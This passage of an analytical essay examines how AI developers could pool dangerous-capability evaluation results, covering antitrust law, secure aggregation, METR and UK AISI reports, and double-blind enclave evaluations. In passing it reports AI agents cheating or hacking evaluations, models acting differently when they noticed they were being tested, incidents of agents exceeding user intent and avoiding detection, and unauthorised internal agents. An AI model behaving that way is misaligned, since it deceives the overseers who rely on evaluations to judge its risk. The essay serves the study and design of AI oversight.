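A statistical pool needs much less antitrust protection than a coordinated slowdown. According to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), a July 2026 bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would exempt only the sharing of threat information. Whether the exemption would cover a threshold count depends on how the final text defines a threat. Existing law may also be more permissive than the dispute suggests, as the lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

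Developers could use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for contracts to carry out joint research, including the collection and exchange of research information. Participants who notify the agencies can also limit any damages to actual harm instead of triple that amount. The act excludes exchanges of prices, costs and sales that the research doesn't reasonably require, but a count of capability results seems closer to the research the act was meant to protect.

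Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review, which seems a better first step than waiting for Congress. In a review, the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Felstead suggests that companies may have avoided this because the department can decline to answer, which would leave them more uncertain than before. A favourable answer also wouldn't bind the department forever or stop private lawsuits. But a pool is unusually easy to describe in advance, since the developers can specify the exact question, delay, noise and recipients.

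### What encryption changes

Encryption probably changes the antitrust question very little, since that question depends mainly on what competitors learn and how it affects competition. If Agri Stats had used secure multiparty computation to produce reports with the same prices and rankings, the processors could still have identified the same plants and raised their own prices by the same amount.

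Secure aggregation would have prevented one kind of leak. According to the complaint, an Agri Stats account manager told Cargill how its ground turkey prices compared with those of other suppliers at particular grocery chains. An intermediary that never sees the companies' data can't pass them on in an email or a consulting session.

Noise is more relevant than encryption because it changes what competitors receive, but it doesn't remove the concern about sharing accurate industry totals, such as the freezer stocks. The developers could reduce that concern by publishing the result to everyone at once. When the settlement was announced, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the department's Antitrust Division, called it a "significant red flag" when companies consider information too sensitive for the wider market but share it with their closest competitors.

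Encryption could also make a pool harder to supervise. Before Express Markets adds a product category, it must give the government the raw data behind its calculations and the names of the processors that supplied that data. The operator of a secure-aggregation pool would have no raw data to hand over, so a regulator that suspected a problem would have to ask each developer for its records.

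## METR and the UK AI Security Institute: a trusted evaluator does the pooling

Two organisations already publish reports that cover several AI developers, and both work from the raw data. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models, has drawn on private information from four developers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, combines the results of its own tests on developers' models. Unlike the servers in Boston, both have to be trusted with the raw data, but they can also notice misleading numbers that would not be visible in a sum.

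### Four developers and one public report

In late 2025 METR planned to assess each company separately and then combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry, according to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). The first product was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the process had four steps:

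1. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. It also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.
2. METR wrote a private report for each developer.
3. Each developer approved the non-public information about itself that METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote one public report on the industry. It sent the developers a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not a request for approval.

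The developers could not veto the industry report, although METR had needed companies' approval for some earlier evaluations. The report's main result was a judgement about the risk of AI agents running inside these companies without permission, so there was no pooled statistic to add noise to.

METR acknowledges limits to this arrangement. A developer could withdraw silently at any point before it approved any disclosures. It could also redact or anonymize non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it calls subjective. METR also tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies, and it sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It says its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced these choices.

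Avoiding comparisons, like secure aggregation, makes it harder to tell which developer a finding is about. But a developer has no ε to check beforehand and must rely on METR's discretion. It does get to see the facts about itself before METR releases them, whereas the SCRAM firms had to decide whether to unlock their totals before seeing them.

METR expected to run a similar process in late 2026, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise for August to October. The publications that best match those dates are about Anthropic alone. If they report on the second round, that round was much more in-depth than the first but did not pool results across developers.

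The terms also varied between publications. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic did neither. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so. A pool that relied on an evaluator would need the same terms for every developer, or readers couldn't tell whether a developer looked safer because of its models or its contract.

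### A "no" that was nearly a "yes"

In a public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

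Suppose six developers had pooled their answers to the question "Has AI at least doubled the pace of your research?" Going by its public statement, Anthropic would have entered a 0, the same as a developer whose research hadn't sped up at all. Secure aggregation would have added that 0 correctly, but nobody could have asked how close Anthropic was to doubling its pace.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also questioned how Anthropic had applied one of its own thresholds. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. One disputed answer of this kind changes a count by 1, about as much as the noise does at ε = 1. Readers can allow for the noise because they know its distribution, but they have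 no distribution for how generously developers interpret their own thresholds.

An evaluator can also catch models that cheat. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), agents had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in some runs of long tasks that at first appeared successful. A developer that counted passes without reading the transcripts would unknowingly contribute too high a number. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found no model reasoning openly about doing so, though a few noticed that they were being tested and acted differently.

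Incident reports may benefit most from having one evaluator read them all. METR collected incidents from public documents, from companies' private reports and from its own tests, and plotted them on one chart. One axis shows how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and the other shows how much it did to avoid detection. The Frontier Model Forum had warned that companies define incidents differently, so their combined counts mean little. Scoring every incident on the same scales largely solves this problem, although an evaluator still can't score an incident that a company never reports.

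All this takes far more material than a developer would put into a pool. For a preliminary assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own.

The public may not see the material. In the October assessment, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. A different evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from the same files, and outsiders cannot check.

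Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, sees this as a reason to publish much more. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outsiders can judge an evaluator only if they can see the evidence behind its conclusions. It adds that developers need to know what their competitors do in enough detail to copy it, and that a private programme for sharing evidence between companies has "been tried and it's very difficult in practice". Her argument applies even more strongly to a pooled threshold count than to a redacted report, because a count contains no evidence. A developer could learn from the count that its rivals have reached the same point, but not how they are dealing with it.

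Redaction terms may be improving. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms announced by one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If Apollo learns something only from talking to employees, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof before publishing it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal.

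### AISI's unlabelled charts

AISI has tested more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025 and does not label any models or companies. AISI wanted to show trends rather than compare developers. It aims to publish regular editions.

Because AISI ran the tests itself, its scores are more comparable than scores from six developers with six different test set-ups would be. Each model normally attempted each task ten times, so a model that succeeded three times scored 0.3 on that task. AISI averaged these rates across tasks to get the model's overall score. The charts then show lines that track the best score so far. If model i has the score sᵢ and the release date rᵢ, the height of the line at date t is

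L(t) = the largest sᵢ among models with rᵢ ≤ t.

This combines results across tasks but not across developers. Each step in the line is one model's score. The line is a running maximum, the kind of statistic that needed the most noise in the six-developer example.

To see what a reader could infer, suppose AISI tested four invented models, W, X, Y and Z.

| Model | Released | Score | What the line shows |
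|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 January | 30% | Starts at 30% |
| X | 14 March | 25% | No change |
| Y | 2 June | 45% | Rises to 45% |
| Z | 20 September | 40% | No change |

Because release dates are public, a reader who knows that AISI tested these four can match the step in June to Y and see that Y scored 45%. They also learn that X scored at most 30% and Z at most 45%.

The real charts are harder to decode, but perhaps not by much. If a chart 1,000 pixels wide covers three years, each pixel represents about a day. If 30 models had come out at random times between January 2022 and October 2025, each would have had an 88% chance of having no other release within three days of its own. Real launches tend to cluster, and AISI doesn't list which models it tested, so a reader could identify a model from its date less often than that. AISI also evaluated later versions of some models but plotted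 them at the original release date.

Other comparisons also give clues to the models' identities. AISI mentions two models, released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. Anyone with a list of launch dates can narrow down the possible pairs, and the developer with the weaker safeguards might well recognise its own model.

None of this is a serious breach, since the models were already on the market. But it means leaving out names gave the developers little formal protection. For unreleased models, AISI would need a different design, such as a count, with noise added, of how many had passed a given score.

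An evaluator that already holds six threshold answers can add geometric noise to the count once and publish the result, with the same accuracy and the same ε as the joint protocol. METR and AISI describe redacting, anonymizing and leaving out names, but neither describes adding noise to hide a developer's result.

### Who leaves the pool

In METR's pilot, a developer could have read METR's private report on it and then withdrawn without the public ever learning that it had taken part. Four developers stayed to the end, and outsiders can't tell whether any others took part and withdrew.

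A right to leave biases any pooled figure if developers with bad results use it more. Suppose half of all developers have crossed a capability threshold. Those that crossed leave the pool with probability w, and the others leave with probability v. Among the developers that stay, the expected share that crossed is about

(1 − w) / ((1 − w) + (1 − v)),

and the probability that a developer that left had crossed is

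w / (w + v).

The true share is 50% in every row of the table.

| Chance of leaving if crossed | Chance of leaving if not | Share crossed among those that stay | Chance that one that left had crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 10% | 44% | 75% |
| 50% | 10% | 36% | 83% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 0% | 33% | 100% |

The six invented developers show the same effect. A, B, D and F had crossed the threshold, so the true count was 4 of 6. If D and F leave silently, the pool publishes "2 of 4", and an official concludes that half the industry has crossed when two-thirds has. Geometric noise averages out over many quarterly releases, but the index will be biased low for as long as D and F stay away.

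Announcing who left would let officials correct for the bias, but it would expose D and F. In the third row of the table, an outsider who sees a developer leave becomes 83% confident that it had crossed. A rival who knew all five other answers would become that confident from a noisy count with ε = 1.6, but this outsider doesn't need to know anything about the other developers. Adding more noise to the count wouldn't protect the developer that left, because its answer isn't in the count.

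The pool could instead publish the number of withdrawals without the names. Officials who read "2 of 4, with two withdrawals" would know that the true count was between 2 and 4. Readers who didn't know which developers had stayed still couldn't pick out D and F from the six.

Silent exit also stops working once the evaluator names its participants. METR has named Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so if a second industry report covered only three of them, readers could tell which one was missing. They would still have to guess why, and innocent reasons for leaving, such as a legal delay, make an exit less revealing. If 30% of developers that hadn't crossed also left, an outsider would be only 63% confident that a departing developer had crossed, with w still at 50%.

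METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) covers both problems on a smaller scale. It warns staff that confirming METR does *not* have access to something "reveals information by exclusion". It also tells them not to say, outside official communications, that no lab can come close to doing some task, a statement that would amount to publishing an exact count of 0.

A binding commitment would remove most of the bias. Developers would join before anyone ran the test and give up the right to leave afterward. Some bias could remain because a developer may have a good idea of its result in advance. Requiring everyone's consent to publish, as SCRAM did, would prevent a biased figure, but often no figure would be published. With the probabilities in the third row, each developer leaves 30% of the time, so all six would stay only 12% of the time.

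An evaluator can also test a model without the developer's help, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen models. This works only for models that outsiders can use, so it can't replace a developer's missing answer about an internal model, and internal models are where pooling would add the most.

### Trusting whoever holds the data

An evaluator's files are readable, unlike the masked figures on the Boston server. METR (2026) described two security incidents from that spring. In March, someone broke into a researcher's personal server and stole a key to public models. In May, while attackers were probing its systems, METR accidentally left open a route into a database of unpublished evaluation data, which contained some sensitive model data by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes the attackers never discovered it, and has since separated its public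 systems from its internal ones.

METR appears to take confidentiality seriously. It sorts information into six levels of it, refers to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see the model's output. But in the May incident, someone put data in the wrong place, which can happen even when everyone means to keep their promises. Secret sharing protects against this kind of mistake as long as separate organisations hold the shares.

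Independence is harder to achieve. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It accepts no payment for its assessments, but companies give it free use of their models. This support is not trivial, since the thief in March used up about $600,000 in credits that a developer had donated.

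Gyges is probably right that METR can't act like a bank regulator, but a pool only needs someone who will keep the answers secret, add them up correctly and refuse to soften the total. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold is some evidence that it will contradict a company it depends on. Its admission that it left out some unflattering claims is evidence against this, though METR says those claims were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

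Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has started giving a METR team "employee-like access" because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of that information would be useful to malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. A developer that gives METR this much access may see little point in also splitting one yes-or-no answer into six random shares. Cryptography would matter more to a developer that trusts no single evaluator, or in a pool whose members can't agree on one.

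### A standards body as a possible host

A new organisation might do the pooling. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

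The comparison with FINRA is limited because US law requires most stockbrokers to join FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. A voluntary body would have the same trouble with withdrawals as METR's pilot. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would come closer to FINRA by requiring developers to embed outside evaluators.

If the body tested every member's models itself, it would already hold the results and could publish a noisy count without any special protocol. The results would also all come from the same test. But members would be giving their most sensitive results to an organisation that three of them had founded, and some, such as Meta, might object.

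The Boston arrangement suggests a compromise in which the new body runs one server and an organisation with no ties to its founders runs the other. Meta would then have to trust only the second organisation. The body would also need more members than its three founders. In a pool of three, an error of 1 is a third of the scale, and any two members could share their results and subtract them from the total to work out the third's.

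Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find flaws but "can't change companies' behavior" without other measures. She listed common measurement standards, ways to report failed checks to outsiders, and a duty to fix what the tests find. Common standards would directly help a pool, because adding up six developers' answers is useful only if all six mean the same thing by "crossed". A standards body could settle that definition even if it never hosted the pool.

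## Double-blind evaluation: checking that contributed results are true

A standards body could define "crossed the threshold" for six developers, but secure aggregation would hide a developer that ignored the definition. If B enters a 0 instead of its true 1, the exact total falls from 4 to 3, but the protocol still runs normally and B's shares look as random as anyone else's.

B also learns as much by lying as by telling the truth, because it can add 1 back to the published count, while its rivals and any officials get a count that is too low. Noise makes the lie harder to detect. At ε = 1, noise alone lowers the count by at least 1 about 27% of the time, so a surprisingly low count doesn't show that anyone lied.

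### What a validity proof shows

Cryptography can at least force B to enter a 0 or a 1. Suppose each developer splits its answer, x, between two servers that work modulo 101. The product x(x − 1) is 0 if x is 0 or 1, and never otherwise, because 101 is prime. Neither server knows x, and multiplying numbers that are split into shares is harder than adding them. The developer therefore does the multiplication, and the servers check it:

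1. The developer picks a random number s and defines the line f(u) = x + su, which equals the secret answer at u = 0.
2. It calculates h(u) = f(u) · (f(u) − 1) and sends each server shares of the coefficients of f and h.
3. The servers pick a random u between 1 and 100. They combine their shares to reveal h(0), f(u) and h(u), and nothing else.
4. They accept the entry if h(0) = 0 and h(u) = f(u) · (f(u) − 1).

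Suppose A's answer is 1 and it picks s = 20. Then f(u) = 1 + 20u, and h(u) = 20u + 400u². If the servers pick u = 3, they see f(3) = 61 and h(3) = 24. These match because 61 × 60 = 3,660, which is 24 modulo 101. The 61 doesn't reveal A's answer, since a developer with answer 0 and s = 54 would also produce 61.

If B tried to enter −1, the true h(0) would be 2, so B would have to send a false h to pass the check at 0. Two different quadratics agree at at most two points, so the servers would catch B at least 98% of the time. Real systems use much larger primes, which make B's chance of escaping detection negligible. Prio's proofs use a more general version of this method.

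But a false 0 still passes, whether the developer lied about its result, never ran the test, ran it on last year's model, or gave up after one attempt. Detecting any of these requires evidence about the test itself.

### Why both sides need secrecy

The obvious remedy is for an outside evaluator to bring the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that this works well only if both sides can keep secrets. There is a "mutual privacy problem" if the evaluator needs to know something the model's owner wants to hide, and the owner needs to know something the evaluator wants to hide.

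A developer wants to hide its model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture, and any version without safeguards, even though each could help an evaluator. The evaluator wants to hide its questions and scoring methods. The developer may not particularly want to read the questions, but it wants to be sure the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and monitoring the evaluator could reveal the questions.

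Evaluators usually test private models through an interface that the developer runs, so they have to trust the developer not to record their questions. Leaked questions could distort a pool's count in either direction, because a developer could train its model to fail them, or they could accidentally end up in the training data and raise the model's score. Bucknall and colleagues compare deliberate cheating to Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which software recognised the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel.

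Some proposals use zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. A developer could use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular score. But in the two auditing schemes that Bucknall and colleagues examine, the developer sees the whole audit, including the evaluator's questions.

A reasonable objection to hiding the evaluator's methods is that developers know their own models best. After METR's predecessor tested an Anthropic model, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get most of this benefit from better access and information, though they would have to rediscover some things for themselves. That seems right for a fixed set of questions, but less convincing for an open-ended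 search for dangerous behaviour, where an evaluator working alone may never find a prompt that elicits it.

### How attestation works

A secure enclave lets the developer and the evaluator put their secrets on the same computer without showing them to each other. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, so the company that owns the computer can't read what's there.

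Remote attestation lets outsiders check which software the enclave is running. As each layer of software loads, the system computes that layer's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, and the developer and the evaluator each compare them with the values they expect before sending any data. Each also supplies a fresh random number that the report must include, so nobody can reuse an old report.

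A hash identifies a program, but a correctly attested program could still copy the questions to the developer, so someone has to read the code. *Double Blind Evals* recommends reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the public source code and get the same hash. For code that one side wants to hide, it proposes an allow-list of functions from public libraries, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The hidden code may call only these functions.

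All of this assumes that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude. Enclaves also depend on hardware that has had security flaws.

### A trial with public stand-ins

OpenMined tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe four steps:

1. Anthropic and the institute each put an asset on its own server, along with an invented mock version in the same format. Anthropic's stand-in was GPT-2, and the institute's was five rows of a public biology dataset.
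2. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock versions and submitted it with rules about who would receive the result.
3. Both organisations reviewed and approved the code. They could also check the enclave's attestation for themselves.
4. The enclave received the model and the questions through encrypted channels, ran the code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

The enclave's certificates showed that it had run only the code both sides had approved. The setup hid the weights from the institute and the questions from Anthropic, but the institute could see the model's architecture and Anthropic could see the evaluation code.

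*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* reports that the evaluation took under two hours to run. Trask and colleagues give a more precise figure of 28 minutes and 3 seconds for writing, approving and running the computation with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or 4%. People spent the rest reaching agreement, even though neither side had any secrets at risk.

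Five questions are far too few to measure a model's abilities, but the trial was meant to test the procedure. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial didn't achieve the central goal of having two organisations protect assets that were actually confidential.

### Google's double-blind pilots

Google announced that step on 27 August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare the aim to making sure a student hasn't seen the exam paper. Two evaluators separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used unreleased questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the engineering consortium MLCommons. The questions covered weapons,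 cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The procedure was similar to the one in 2024, and OpenMined's PySyft software managed submissions and approvals. The enclave ran on Google Cloud, with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 graphics chip. Google streamed the weights into it, and the evaluators sent encrypted prompts. The evaluators never saw the weights, and Google never saw the prompts or the model's responses. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the responses in its run.

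*Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the pilots, gives no scores, running times or financial costs. It says the enclave adds under 5% computing overhead, but that figure comes from NVIDIA, not the pilots. It identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, which fits the timings from 2024.

The attestation was also weaker than ideal. Google's model relied on proprietary code that the team couldn't replace with public libraries in the time available, so the evaluators couldn't inspect everything that handled their prompts. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

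Google therefore owned the model, the cloud and part of the checking process. AVERI may have accepted this, but Google's rivals might not. Uninspected code could in principle recognise a test and answer differently, as Volkswagen's software did in emissions tests, though there is no sign that this happened here. A pool could reduce the worry by running each developer's enclave on another company's cloud, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud computing. In the 2024 trial, the enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft was neither the developer nor the evaluator.

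The pilots hid the weights and the prompts but not the results, which a pool needs to protect. AVERI read the responses and knew how the model had done. If AVERI tested all six developers' models this way, it would hold all six results, and the developers would have to trust it as they would trust METR.

The US government is studying similar methods. In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two organizations will use PySyft and later software to run evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential. The findings will inform voluntary standards. A pool would need to know what counts as adequate attestation before relying on any, and the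 agreement could help settle that.

### A proposed design for attested counts

An enclave could send its result straight into a secure sum. Nobody appears to have built such a system, so the design below is a proposal. It involves the six invented developers, an evaluator with a secret automated test, and two independent servers that add up the answers.

1. The developers and the evaluator agree on the type of test, the passing score, the number of attempts, the tools that the models may use and the amount of noise. The evaluator keeps the questions secret.
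2. Each developer registers a hash of the weights it will submit and receives a session number that works only once.
3. A cloud company other than the developer starts an enclave. The developer, the evaluator and both servers check its attestation.
4. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted. The program stops if the weights don't match the registered hash.
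5. The program runs the test, grades the answers and turns the score into a 1 or a 0.
6. It splits that bit into two shares, signs each share together with the session number, and sends one to each server. Only then does the developer learn its score.
7. The servers check the signatures and add up their shares. Each adds its own draw of geometric noise, and they publish the combined total.

Suppose A's model scores 62 and the passing score is 50. The approved program might send 37 to one server and 65 to the other, which sum to 1 modulo 101. Neither server can tell from its own share whether the model passed, and A can't alter a share without invalidating its signature. The shares need no separate validity proof because the program can produce only a 0 or a 1. With two draws of noise at ε = 1, the published count would be exactly right 28% of the time.

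The order in step 6 matters because whoever hosts an enclave can always switch it off, as *Double Blind Evals* explains. If A saw a bad score before the shares went out, it could ask the host to stop the session and blame a technical fault. The pool would then have the same bias as one whose members can leave silently.

A simpler design would use one enclave to compute the whole sum. *Double Blind Evals* gives the classic example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both send their balances to an enclave whose program outputs only the answer. Six developers could likewise send their results to one enclave, and its program could add noise just once, which would make the count exact 46% of the time. But anyone who broke into that enclave would get all six developers' results, whereas breaking into A's enclave in the two-server design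 would expose only A's.

In both designs, if no person reads the model's answers, a pass achieved by cheating may go unnoticed. NIST advises evaluators to review transcripts for cheating and suggests that AI tools can help. The pool could put such a tool inside the enclave, but everyone would then have to trust another model's judgement. Letting the evaluator read the transcripts would be more reliable but would reveal the results to them.

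### Which model was tested?

The registered hash proves which weights the enclave used, but not that they belong to the developer's newest or most capable model. A developer could register an older model, or train a version to do badly on biology, and the attestation would still be valid.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every model version an arbitrary identifier, so that evaluators can check whether the version they tested is the one the public gets. *Enabling External Scrutiny* deferred protection against model swapping to future systems. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has committed to building a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that others could trace them to specific weights. If it works, customers could check that a released model is the one evaluated in the enclave. Internal models have no outside customers, so the pool would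 need an evaluator with access to company records, or it would have to rely on the developer's word.

Safeguards cause a related problem. Suppose two models could each answer 60% of a set of dangerous biology questions, but one has safeguards that make it refuse a random 80% of the questions. It would score 12% and the other would score 60%, so only one would reach a passing score of 50%, even though they are equally capable. To measure capability, every developer would have to submit a version without safeguards, which is the version it would least like to send to another company's computers.

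A pool couldn't yet assume that the pilots' method would work on the largest models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 13 such chips just to hold its weights. *Double Blind Evals* names enclaves that span many machines as the next milestone.

### How hard did anyone try?

A model's score also depends on elicitation, the work of finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out its full abilities. Suppose six identical models each have a 5% chance of solving a dangerous task on any one attempt, and a single success counts as crossing the threshold. A developer that allows one attempt will report a crossing 5% of the time, compared with 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. If three developers allow one attempt and the other three allow 50, the expected count is about 3, so officials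 would see about half the models crossing the threshold even though all six are identical.

Attestation can enforce the number of attempts because that number is a setting in the program, but it can't show that anyone looked hard for the best prompt. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the first guidance on good evaluation practice from NAAIMES, a network of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The guidance, completed in July 2026, lists elicitation experiments as a step before writing the evaluation code (NAAIMES, 2026). Most of the work of finding a good prompt would therefore happen before the enclave started. The pool could require a minimum budget for those experiments, but someone would have to check how the developer had spent it.

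A developer could also choose which result to contribute. *Double Blind Evals* recounts that one leading lab tested 27 private variants of its models on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer. With dangerous capabilities, a developer would be tempted to publish the lowest scorer. If a model has a 70% chance of crossing the threshold in any one run, a developer that can pick from five runs has an 83% chance of getting at least one "no" to report. Single-use session numbers would prevent a developer from picking among runs, and secret questions would prevent it from rehearsing the exact test. But it could still try several versions of its model on similar questions and register the weakest.

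### Do the answers mean the same thing?

Running the same attested program in all six enclaves would solve much of the comparability problem. CAISI, in advice published by NIST, recommends setting clear rules in the task instructions and standardising what AI agents may do on each benchmark. A pool could write those rules into the program so that, for example, every developer's agent had the same web access.

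Identical conditions aren't always fair, however. If the program gives every model the same tools, it may favour models trained with similar ones. If each developer brings its own tools, the scores measure the whole system's performance, which may be what officials care about, but the program is no longer the same for everyone.

The thresholds are harder to standardise. One company's safety policy might set its biology threshold at real help for a novice, and another's at help for an expert. A shared test with a passing score of 50% would give consistent answers, but they might not match either company's threshold. Officials who read "4 of 6 crossed" could easily assume that four companies had triggered their own safety commitments, when four models had only passed the pool's test.

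Many developers also base threshold decisions on expert-led exercises and uplift studies. An enclave can attest to the software participants used, but not to how skilled they were or how hard they tried.
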